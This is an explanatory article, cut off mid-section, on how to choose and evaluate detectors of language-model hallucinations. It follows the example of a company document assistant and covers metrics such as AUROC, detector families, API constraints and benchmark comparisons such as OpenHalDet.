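# Choosing a hallucination detector when none is reliable in every setting

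## What a hallucination detector measures and how it is scored

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether a language model's output contains false or unsupported content, which researchers call hallucination. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and the result can be fluent but wrong. Researchers have published many detection methods. Some compare an answer with a source document, some ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement, and some read signals from inside the model. Alansari and Luqman (2025) reviewed these families of methods in *Large Language Models Hallucination* and concluded that a single approach will struggle to perform well in all circumstances. Anyone who needs a detector therefore has to choose one for a particular job.

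Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents such as the handbook, the travel policy and the IT guides. When an employee asks how many days of leave carry over into next year, a search program finds the relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most answers are fine, but occasionally one contains a deadline or a sum that appears in no document, and somebody acts on it. The company wants to check each answer automatically before the employee relies on it. Its team has to decide what counts as an error and understand the numbers that researchers and vendors report for detectors.

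### Unsupported is not the same as untrue

A hallucination is content in a model's output that is false or that the designated source does not support. Faithfulness is agreement with the source text the model was given, while factuality is agreement with facts about the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues distinguished the terms this way in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) because some researchers had used "factuality" to mean agreement with the source.

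An answer can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. Suppose a company's travel policy caps hotels in Munich at €150 a night, and an assistant replies, "The limit is €150 a night. Book early for late September, when Oktoberfest fills the city." The remark about Oktoberfest is true, but nothing in the policy supports it. If the policy still lists a mileage rate of 30 cents after the company has raised it to 35, an assistant that answers "30 cents" is faithful to the policy but wrong.

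Ji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as an addition that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source, and they note that such additions are sometimes correct and even useful. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, for example by giving a price of "€180 a night" when the source gives a different one.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two rules for labelling answers. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support in the reference text. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is untrue. The rules mostly agree on the hotel question. "€150" passes both and "€180" fails both. "€150, breakfast included" also fails both if the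 company does not pay for breakfast. The Oktoberfest answer fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual-correctness rule.

The right rule depends on the use, and sometimes there is no right answer until someone picks a standard. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one working on general-knowledge questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify which reference counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

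The natural choice for the company is to treat the documents as true and let them take precedence in any conflict. That makes faithfulness the target, as it often is when a model answers from supplied evidence. As a result, even a good detector will flag the harmless Oktoberfest remark. It will also pass the outdated mileage rate, because the answer matches the page, so somebody has to correct the page itself.

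### Whole answers, claims and spans

A six-sentence answer about parental leave might contain one wrong deadline. A response-level detector gives the whole answer a single score. A claim-level detector splits the answer into separate statements and scores each one. A span-level detector marks the wrong text, which may be a sentence, a phrase or a single name. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) describes the response level as the most widely studied setting.

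A response-level score is enough to decide whether to withhold an answer, but it doesn't show a reviewer where to look. Finer units have other problems. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that claim-level results depend on how the program splits the answer into claims. They also show that the same span prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, named entities or sentences, each with its usual metric.

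The unit also limits which errors a detector can find. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built detectors that can flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They acknowledge that many errors are false claims about how real things are related. For example, "The finance team approves trips over €1,000" contains no invented entity, but it is wrong if the line manager approves them.

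The company only has to decide whether an employee should rely on an answer as it stands, so the scoring below can treat each answer as a whole.

### Ten answers and two detectors

Most detectors give each answer a score, with higher scores for higher risk. The system flags every answer that scores above a threshold. Suppose a colleague from the personnel department checks ten of the assistant's answers against the documents, and the team runs two detectors on the same ten. The figures are invented, and "correct" means that the documents support the whole answer.

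| No. | Answer about | Checker's label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave carried over | hallucinated | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Laptop replacement | hallucinated | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Sick-note deadline | hallucinated | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Office opening hours | correct | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 | Class of train travel | correct | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Parental leave | correct | 0.45 | 0.40 |
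| 7 | Pension contributions | correct | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Hotel limit | hallucinated | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 9 | Notice period | correct | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 10 | Parking permits | correct | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With the threshold at 0.50, Detector A flags answers 1 to 5, and Detector B flags answers 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. All the usual measures can be calculated by counting.

| Measure | What it is | Detector A | Detector B |
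|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all answers that are hallucinated | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Recall | share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |
| False alarm rate | share of correct answers that the detector flags | 2/6 = 33% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Precision | share of flagged answers that are hallucinated | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of correct answers left unflagged | (75% + 67%)/2 = 71% | (100% + 83%)/2 = 92% |
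| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | share of hallucinated–correct pairs in the right order | 20/24 = 0.83 | 20/24 = 0.83 |

The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many correct answers get flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are flagged, and precision is the share of flags that are right. Detector A flags a third of the correct answers, and two fifths of its flags are wrong, so its precision is 60%. Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the detector's behavior doesn't. In a simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024), a classifier with fixed recall and false alarm rate had a precision of 87% when about a tenth of the cases were positive and 39% when a hundredth were.

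The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, because a useless detector can score well on it. A detector that never flags anything would be right on six of these ten answers, and on 98% of answers in a service where 2% are hallucinated. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

Some detectors return only a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to adjust. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results for one such detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that human annotators have checked against their sources. The detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. The annotators had marked 740 of those as hallucinated and 176 as clean, so precision was 80.8%. Recall was 78.5%, which implies that the detector missed roughly 200 hallucinated responses and flagged about one in ten clean ones.

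### The same AUROC, a different detector in use

AUROC is the figure that research papers quote most. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, but the number has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The formula in *D²HScore* (2025) amounts to counting pairs:

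AUROC = (pairs in which the hallucinated answer scores higher) ÷ (hallucinated answers × correct answers)

Four hallucinated and six correct answers make 24 pairs. In Detector A's column, answers 1, 2 and 3 each outscore all six correct answers, which gives 18 pairs. Answer 8, at 0.30, outscores only answers 9 and 10, which brings the total to 20. In Detector B's column, each of the four hallucinated answers outscores every correct answer except number 9, which also gives 20 pairs.

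Researchers like AUROC because they don't have to choose a threshold first. *Grounding Probes* (2026) makes it the main metric because detectors score on different scales, where one detector's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 3 to 40. AUROC has a long history in medicine, and *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (2022) reports critics' objection that patients do not arrive at the clinic in pairs, one ill and one healthy. Critics also object that AUROC averages over thresholds no doctor would use. The company's answers also arrive one at a time, and the system has to flag each one or let it through.

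Although Detector B looked clearly better at a threshold of 0.50, which detector is better depends on how the company uses the flags. Their equal AUROCs don't show this difference. If the company blocks flagged answers outright and will not accept blocking a correct one, Detector A is better. With a threshold of 0.70, it blocks no correct answers and still catches three of the four hallucinations. Detector B gives its highest score to answer 9, which is correct, so a threshold high enough to spare that answer catches nothing. If a flag only adds a note advising the employee to check, and the company wants every hallucination caught, Detector B is better. It catches all four with one false alarm, while Detector A needs a threshold below 0.30 and also flags four of the six correct answers.

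Ten made-up answers are weak evidence, but Richardson and colleagues simulated the same situation with 10,000 cases. Their two classifiers had indistinguishable full AUROCs but differed clearly when the comparison was limited to false alarm rates of 10% or less. They advise against comparing areas under ROC curves when the curves cross.

Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ in recall at the same false alarm rate. Obeso and colleagues reported AUROC and recall at a 10% false alarm rate. They tested two measures of the model's uncertainty on long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next words, had an AUROC of 0.712 and caught 30% of the invented entities. Semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning, had a nearly identical AUROC of 0.714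 but caught 39%. They also compared two probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal states, on mathematics problems. The probe with the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.864) had the lower recall (65% against 69%).

The best result on the long answers was an AUROC of 0.90. Even that detector had a recall of only 72% at a 10% false alarm rate, so it missed more than a quarter of the invented entities.

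### What "reliable across settings" would require

The company's ten answers come from one assistant in one month. Later, staff will ask about different topics, someone will want summaries as well as answers, and the supplier will replace the model. A detector is reliable across such changes if it still ranks hallucinated outputs above correct ones about as well as before, and if its recall and false alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance stay about the same.

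How well a detector ranks answers can differ even between similar models. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.69 for semantic entropy on one small model and 0.89 on another of the same size, using the same dataset of trivia questions. But the models gave only twelve and five correct answers, and the margins of error overlap, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

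AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks its outputs, so it can stay the same while the detector's results at a fixed threshold change. If every score in Detector A's column were halved, the order would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.50 would flag nothing. *REALIS* (2026) found a similar problem in detectors of AI-generated images, which are scored with the same measures. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, average recall fell from 72% on its validation images to 45% on a harder set. One detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on the harder set but a recall of 12%, because it scored nearly every image, real or generated, below the threshold.

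A team that has labelled examples from a new setting can restore recall by resetting the threshold, but the false alarm rate may then be too high to accept. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that compares texts through embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning, and held recall near 95% on four datasets. The false alarm rate was zero on a dataset with artificial hallucinations, and 50%, 88% and 100% on the other three.

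## Which detectors can run in a given system, and what each kind misses

Detectors need different inputs, so a team can rule many of them out before comparing their accuracy. Li and colleagues group detectors by the access they need to the model that wrote the text. A black-box detector needs only the text. A grey-box detector also needs the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. A white-box detector needs the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes while producing each word.

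Detectors also differ in what they measure. Some estimate how uncertain the model was when it wrote the answer, and others compare the answer with a document. For the company with the staff assistant, this difference matters more than the level of access.

### Detectors that measure the model's uncertainty

The simplest detector has the model rate its own confidence. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a program sends the question and the proposed answer back to the model and asks for its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer is completely correct. The risk score is one minus that number, or 0.5 if the reply contains no readable number. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model gives its answer and a confidence rating together. Both versions work with any model because they need only text. But the rating is also generated text, and neither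 version checks the rating or the answer against facts, so a model can give a wrong date with a confidence of 0.95.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales proposed in 2023, checks repeated answers for disagreement, on the theory that invented details change from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues request five more answers to the same question, with the model's temperature (its randomness setting) high enough for the answers to differ. The program compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. One version uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The program averages each sentence's probability of contradiction across the new answers, and the highest average becomes the score for the whole answer.

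In this invented example, the assistant writes, "Use carried-over leave by 31 March. Your line manager approves the dates." Two of the five new answers give a different deadline, and the entailment model returns contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first sentence, which average 0.40. If the second sentence averages 0.05, the answer scores 0.40, the higher of the two averages.

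Token probability is cheaper because it needs no extra answers. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into one score:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given the text before it. A higher perplexity means the text was less predictable to the model. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11.

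Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. If three tokens in a four-token answer have a probability of 0.9 and the fourth, a deadline, has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 1.62. In a forty-token answer with the same uncertain deadline and 0.9 for every other token, it is only 1.15. Window entropy, another method that Wang and colleagues tested, measures uncertainty within short stretches of text, which makes a local problem easier to spot.

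Token probability also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that could write "31 March", "March 31" or "the end of March" divides its probability among three ways of giving the same answer.

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by grouping answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a paper in *Nature* followed in 2024. The program samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. "By 31 March" and "31 March at the latest" belong together. "In spring" does not join them, because it follows from "31 March" but doesn't imply it. The score is the entropy of the clusters:

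H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in cluster c. Li and colleagues weight each sample by the probability the model assigned it, or equally when those probabilities are missing. A team with access only to text can therefore run the method by counting the samples in each cluster.

Suppose the program asks ten times when carried-over leave expires. Seven answers mean 31 March, two mean 30 June and one means 31 December.

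| Meaning cluster | Samples | p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 30 June | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 31 December | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, using natural logarithms. The maximum for ten samples is 2.30 nats, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning.

A high value doesn't always signal an error. If an employee asks for an example of an expense that the company reimburses, ten samples might name ten different expenses and all be right. Long answers are also difficult to score because two six-sentence replies rarely imply each other in full. Almost every sample can end up in its own cluster, so good and bad answers both score near the maximum.

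A probe detects hallucinations from the model's internal states instead of its text. To train one, a team usually collects answers from the model, labels each as correct or hallucinated, and records the internal states for each one. Li and colleagues average those states over the answer's tokens by default, so each answer becomes one list of numbers. A small classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns which patterns go with hallucinated answers.

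Running a trained probe takes little computation beyond generating the answer. But the probe depends on its training examples and may fail on new data. It also works with only one model, so the team has to train a new probe when the supplier replaces that model. Some probes learn to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids generating extra samples. These probes can be no better than semantic entropy itself, and they miss the same errors.

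### Errors that a model makes every time

Now suppose the handbook gives 30 June as the deadline, but the search program has not passed that page to the model. All ten samples give 31 March, so they form one cluster with p = 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions either. Another fifty samples would probably change neither result, because both methods measure how much the answers vary, and the model keeps giving the same wrong one.

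A model might repeat an error like this because of a pattern in its training text. If most of the handbooks it learned from give 31 March, the model is likely to give that date whether or not it applies to this company. A pattern that predicts an answer without determining it is called a spurious correlation, and Wang and colleagues tested how such correlations affect detectors.

One experiment used 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A setting called ρ controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. Small language models were trained on descriptions of 10,000 of these people and then asked where people were born. Half the test concerned people from the training text. The other half concerned new people, made by changing the middle names of those same people, about whom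 the models had no information.

Some detectors separated the two groups well when ρ was 0, but most of them did badly when it was 0.9. At that level, the models tended to give unknown people the birthplace associated with their surname. The detectors included perplexity and a probe, so access to internal states didn't solve the problem. The same failure appeared in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small openly available model, after further training.

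Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. These refusals became rarer as ρ rose, and increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

Nobody can set ρ for existing models, so the researchers used Wikipedia as a stand-in. For short factual questions from the SimpleQA collection, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same articles. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By this measure, the phrase "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the wrong society as with the right one.

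Wang and colleagues could test only stated confidence and agreement among ten answers on GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. Both rose with the overlap. That would be harmless if accuracy rose equally, so the stronger evidence comes from two openly available models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In both, every detector became less accurate as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Overlap in Wikipedia is a rough guide to what a model learned, but the result fits the experiment with invented people, where the researchers controlled the correlation directly.

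They also give a proof for a much simpler predictor than a language model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. In some regions of the data, 99% of the examples share a label, and elsewhere both labels are equally likely. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in a mostly positive region, −0.98 in a mostly negative one, and 0 where both labels are equally likely. The detector treats the absolute value of the predictor's output as its confidence and flags outputs whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.

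Wang and colleagues show that, under technical assumptions, a predictor that fits all its training data and still generalises well will approach a confidence of 0.98 on new examples in the regular regions. Any threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts those examples, including the one in a hundred that breaks the pattern. A predictor that memorised every example and learned no patterns would be easy to check, because its output for anything new would be 0, but it would be useless. The proof concerns a statistical method called kernel regression and applies to neural networks only through an approximation for very wide ones. It makes the failure in language models easier to understand, but the company can't use it to estimate how often its own assistant will make such errors.

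### Detectors that check the answer against evidence

A detector that compares an answer with evidence can catch an error no matter how often the model repeats it. An entailment model makes this comparison directly, taking the retrieved passage as its first input and a sentence from the answer as its second. If the passage gives a deadline of 30 June and the answer says 31 March, the entailment model should label the sentence a contradiction. If the passage gives no deadline, it should label the sentence neither supported nor contradicted.

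Because the company's target is faithfulness, the team should flag sentences with a low probability of entailment. Flagging those with a high probability of contradiction would catch only some of the errors.

This check needs a source text and an entailment model, but no access to the model that wrote the answer. It has several blind spots:

- The entailment model may not receive the whole source. The one that Li and colleagues used in SelfCheckGPT took at most 512 tokens, and their program cut off the rest. With a limit like that, a team has to break long passages into pieces, and an answer that combines two pieces may then look unsupported.
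- The passage may be wrong or out of date. As with the old mileage rate, an answer that matches it passes.
- The answer may be true but beside the point. A part-time employee who receives the rule for full-time staff gets a sentence that the passage fully supports.

A check that needs less computation compares embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, measures whether an answer lies closer to the source text than to the question, because an answer that ignores the source tends to stay near the question. The method has trouble with wrong answers that are worded like correct ones. Marín argues that "Sydney" and "Canberra", as answers to a question about Australia's capital, have similar embeddings because embeddings reflect how people use words and carry no information about which answer is true. He calls this a working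 hypothesis and has no general proof. If he is right, an embedding check would have trouble catching an answer that gives a hotel limit as €180 instead of €150, which is the kind of error the company fears.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess an answer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to label the answers in their benchmark. Along with each answer, they gave it the question, any context, a list of acceptable answers and sometimes a list of known wrong ones. The judge returned a one-sentence reason and labeled the answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention.

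A live assistant has no list of acceptable answers, so the company would give the judge the retrieved passages instead. The company could also write its own standard into the judge's instructions, such as ignoring harmless travel tips like the remark about Oktoberfest. An entailment model doesn't take such instructions.

Without a source, a judge can draw only on what it learned in training. If 31 March was also the more common date in its training text, it may approve the wrong deadline. This risk is probably greatest when the same model writes and judges the answers. A source makes this error less likely, but the judge may still overlook a condition in the passage or give a convincing reason for the wrong label.

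A claim pipeline splits a text into separate claims, finds evidence for each one, checks the claim against the evidence and combines the verdicts. FActScore (2023) and VeriScore (2024) are early examples. The evidence can come from the supplied passages or from a search of a larger collection, so a pipeline can also check an answer that came without a source.

Belikova and Rykov list the choices that shape how the program splits text into claims: how small a claim should be, how much of the sentence it covers, how to make it understandable on its own and which statements to skip as uncheckable. For example, "They expire on 31 March" can't be understood without the sentence before it. If "they" refers to carried-over holiday days, rewriting the sentence as "Holiday days expire on 31 March" turns it into a false rule about all leave, and the pipeline then checks a claim the assistant never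 made.

A search can also find nothing, which leaves a claim undetermined but doesn't make it false. The pipeline checks only what the text states, so it misses omissions. If staff need a manager's approval to carry over leave and the answer leaves that out, every claim can pass and the employee can still get the rule wrong.

### What commercial interfaces expose in 2026

Most companies use a supplier's model through an API. As Marín points out, these APIs don't generally give access to the model's internal states. They have more often provided token probabilities, but in 2026 teams can't count on getting them.

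OpenAI's current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, don't. A team that wants to use perplexity therefore has to choose one of the first three models and turn its reasoning off, which may change the quality of the answers the team wants to check.

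In July 2025, Google began letting developers on its Vertex AI platform see the probability of each token Gemini chose and of its main alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Developers have since reported on Google's forum that they lost this access. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with an error. A later reply reported the same problem with version 2.5.

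These are users' reports, and they conflict over the older version, so a team should send a test request to the exact model it plans to use. It should also be ready for the supplier to withdraw a feature that the detector needs.

Methods that compare repeated answers need only text, but they depend on how much the answers vary. Li and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens. OpenAI tells developers to remove both settings whenever reasoning is on. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports these settings and that they will be ignored if included in a request.

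A team can still ask such a model the same question ten times, but it can't control how much the answers vary, so a threshold from a published experiment may not fit. If the interface ignores a setting without returning an error, the team may not notice that its samples aren't the ones it meant to collect.

### Three questions that shorten the list

A team can now eliminate detectors by asking three questions about its own system.

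1. **Is there a source text to check against?** If so, entailment models, judges that receive the source and claim pipelines come first, because they test whether the source supports the answer. Without a source, entailment against a document is impossible, and a claim pipeline needs a trusted collection to search. If there is no such collection either, the team is left with uncertainty methods and judges that draw on their own training.
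2. **What does the model's provider expose?** If the interface returns only text, perplexity and probes on the provider's model are out. Semantic entropy can still run with equal weights. A model on the company's own servers leaves every kind available.
3. **Must the verdict arrive before the user sees the answer?** If so, the team removes anything that it can't finish within an acceptable wait. A probe or a token-probability score is ready almost as soon as the answer is. An entailment model or a judge adds another step, and a claim pipeline adds several, some of which have to wait for others. If a reviewer can look at the flags the next day, timing rules nothing out.

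If a provider restricts access to its model's internal states, a team can still run a second, openly available model over the finished text and train a probe on that model's internal states. Wang and colleagues list this "observer model" approach among existing detectors. The team has to run the second model and will usually need labelled answers to train the probe.

Suppose the staff assistant uses GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's interface. It retrieves passages for every question but receives no token probabilities, and the company wants each answer checked for hallucinations before the employee reads it.

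| Detector | What it needs | Result for the staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | one more request | can run, but doesn't use the documents |
| Agreement among samples | several more answers | can run at extra cost, but doesn't test support |
| Token probability | token probabilities | ruled out by the interface |
| Semantic entropy | several more answers and an entailment model | can run with equal weights, with the same drawbacks as agreement |
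| Probe | internal states and usually labelled answers | ruled out on GPT-6 Astra; an observer model would need more labels |
| Entailment model | passages | remains |
| LLM judge | passages and another model request | remains |
| Claim pipeline | passages and several processing steps | remains if it is fast enough |

The company can drop the sampling methods. Marín reports that they usually need 5 to 20 generations per question and considers that impractical at scale. Requesting the extra answers in parallel would save time, but the company would still have to pay for them, and sampling would still miss a made-up deadline that the model repeats in every answer. Stated confidence costs little, so the company can keep it as a baseline for later tests. It shouldn't be the only check on whether an employee sees an answer, because a confident reply can still contradict the handbook.

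The company's ten labelled answers are far too few to train a probe on an observer model. The main candidates left are an entailment model and an LLM judge, both working from the retrieved passages. A claim pipeline is also an option if the team can keep the wait short. It needs no new search because the passages have already been retrieved, and it can check several claims at once. If it is still too slow, the company could run it overnight and send the flagged answers to the personnel department, although some employees would already have read those answers.

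An assistant that answers general-knowledge questions through the same interface, with no documents and no trusted collection to search, could use only stated confidence, repeated sampling and a judge without a source. All three can miss an error that the model makes consistently, so the team would do better to find a source before choosing among them.

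## What side-by-side comparisons have found

The company now knows which detectors it can run, but has little evidence of how well they work. Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because researchers usually test their detectors with different models, datasets and settings. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem by running several detectors on the same answers. They also show how much a detector's score changes with the task or the model.

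### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, a 2026 benchmark from Li and colleagues, covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets. Four openly available models answered the questions: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. At 3 to 14 billion parameters, all four are small by current standards. Every detector scored the same answers, and the benchmark compared those scores with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Detectors that compare repeated answers all used the same five extra samples per question.

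Li and colleagues sort the datasets into eight scenarios. The table below gives the best AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. PRISM, MIND and SAPLMA are probes. EigenScore also needs internal states, but it measures how much they differ across repeated answers. SelfCheck-NLI is the version of SelfCheckGPT that checks for contradictions, while SelfCheck-BERT measures how similar the sentences are.

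| Scenario | Best detector | Runner-up | Best detector that needs only text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.82 | SAPLMA, 0.81 | SelfCheck-NLI, 0.74 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | PRISM, 0.80 | SAPLMA, 0.78 | SelfCheck-NLI, 0.71 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.68 | SAPLMA, 0.67 | SelfCheck-NLI, 0.64 |
| Mathematics | MIND, 0.84 | SAPLMA, 0.83 | SelfCheck-NLI, 0.81 |
| Scientific reasoning | PRISM, 0.81 | MIND, 0.79 | SelfCheck-BERT, 0.74 |
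| Computer code | EigenScore, 0.72 | SAPLMA, 0.71 | SelfCheck-BERT, 0.67 |
| Use of software tools | SAPLMA, 0.93 | MIND, 0.92 | SelfCheck-BERT, 0.79 |
| Multilingual questions | SelfCheck-BERT, 0.74 | MIND, 0.73 | SelfCheck-BERT, 0.74 |

Five detectors take first place, but none leads by more than about 0.02, and gaps that small may be due to chance. Li and colleagues estimated 95% confidence intervals for some of the results on Llama-3.2-3B. The interval for MIND runs from 0.85 to 0.88 on almost 2,000 trivia answers. The interval for perplexity runs from 0.30 to 0.77 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with only 33 test answers. HumanEval supplies half of the code score, so EigenScore's narrow lead on code is very weak evidence that it is the better detector there.

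A detector's score can drop sharply when the task or the model changes. SelfCheck-NLI scores 0.81 on mathematics but 0.53, barely better than chance, on scientific reasoning, although the same model wrote both sets of answers. A probe called SEP scores 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.66 with Llama-3.2-3B. On software tool use, the same change of model lowers the perplexity detector's score from 0.83 to 0.66. A company that moves to a smaller model to save money could therefore lose much of its detection accuracy, even with the same detector.

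Averages over all 17 datasets show which detectors perform better across models. In the next table, "self-evaluation" means asking the model whether its answer is correct and using the probability it assigns to that verdict. "Trained" means Li and colleagues fitted the detector to labelled answers.

| Detector | Trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
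| SAPLMA | yes | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | yes | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SEP | yes | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | no | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheck-BERT | no | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | no | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | no | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
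| Semantic entropy | no | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

SAPLMA and MIND beat every untrained detector on all four models. Among the untrained detectors, perplexity and SelfCheck-BERT lead on the two Llama models, while self-evaluation leads on both Qwen models.

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing repeated answers is generally more informative than asking for a confidence rating. The advantage is clear on the two Llama models in the table, but much less so on Qwen3-14B. It disappears on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, where self-evaluation averages 0.74 and stated confidence 0.71 across seven of the datasets, ahead of SelfCheck-BERT at 0.67 and SelfCheck-NLI at 0.64. With a large model, generating five extra answers may therefore not be more informative than asking one extra question.

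### Why the trained probes do so well

The probes had an advantage over perplexity and SelfCheckGPT because they were trained on labelled answers from the same model and dataset they were tested on. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The probes' results therefore estimate what a team could get after labelling plenty of its own data, but they don't show how a probe would do on a dataset it had never seen.

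Two of the probes also differ from the published methods. The original MIND creates its own training labels, and the original SEP learns to predict semantic entropy. Li and colleagues trained both directly on whether answers were correct. This helps explain why SEP scored 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B when semantic entropy itself scored only 0.63. A team that trains SEP in the original way, to avoid labelling answers, shouldn't expect to reach 0.81.

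Training on labelled answers doesn't guarantee a good probe either. ICR Probe, which tracks how internal states change from layer to layer, was also trained this way but averaged only about 0.60.

A smaller run suggests what happens when labels are scarce. Li and colleagues measured resource use on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 60 per dataset for training. SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and MIND 0.63, compared with about 0.72 for both on the same datasets in the full benchmark. These figures are rough because each dataset had only about 20 test answers. Chance clearly had a large effect, since perplexity, which needs no training, rose from 0.67 to 0.77 in the smaller run. Still, a team with a few dozen labelled answers has little reason to expect the results at the top of the table.

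### Odd entries in the OpenHalDet results

No AUROC in OpenHalDet's main results is below 0.50. This is surprising because many of the detectors are weak, and a detector that scored answers at random should fall slightly below 0.50 in about half of its results.

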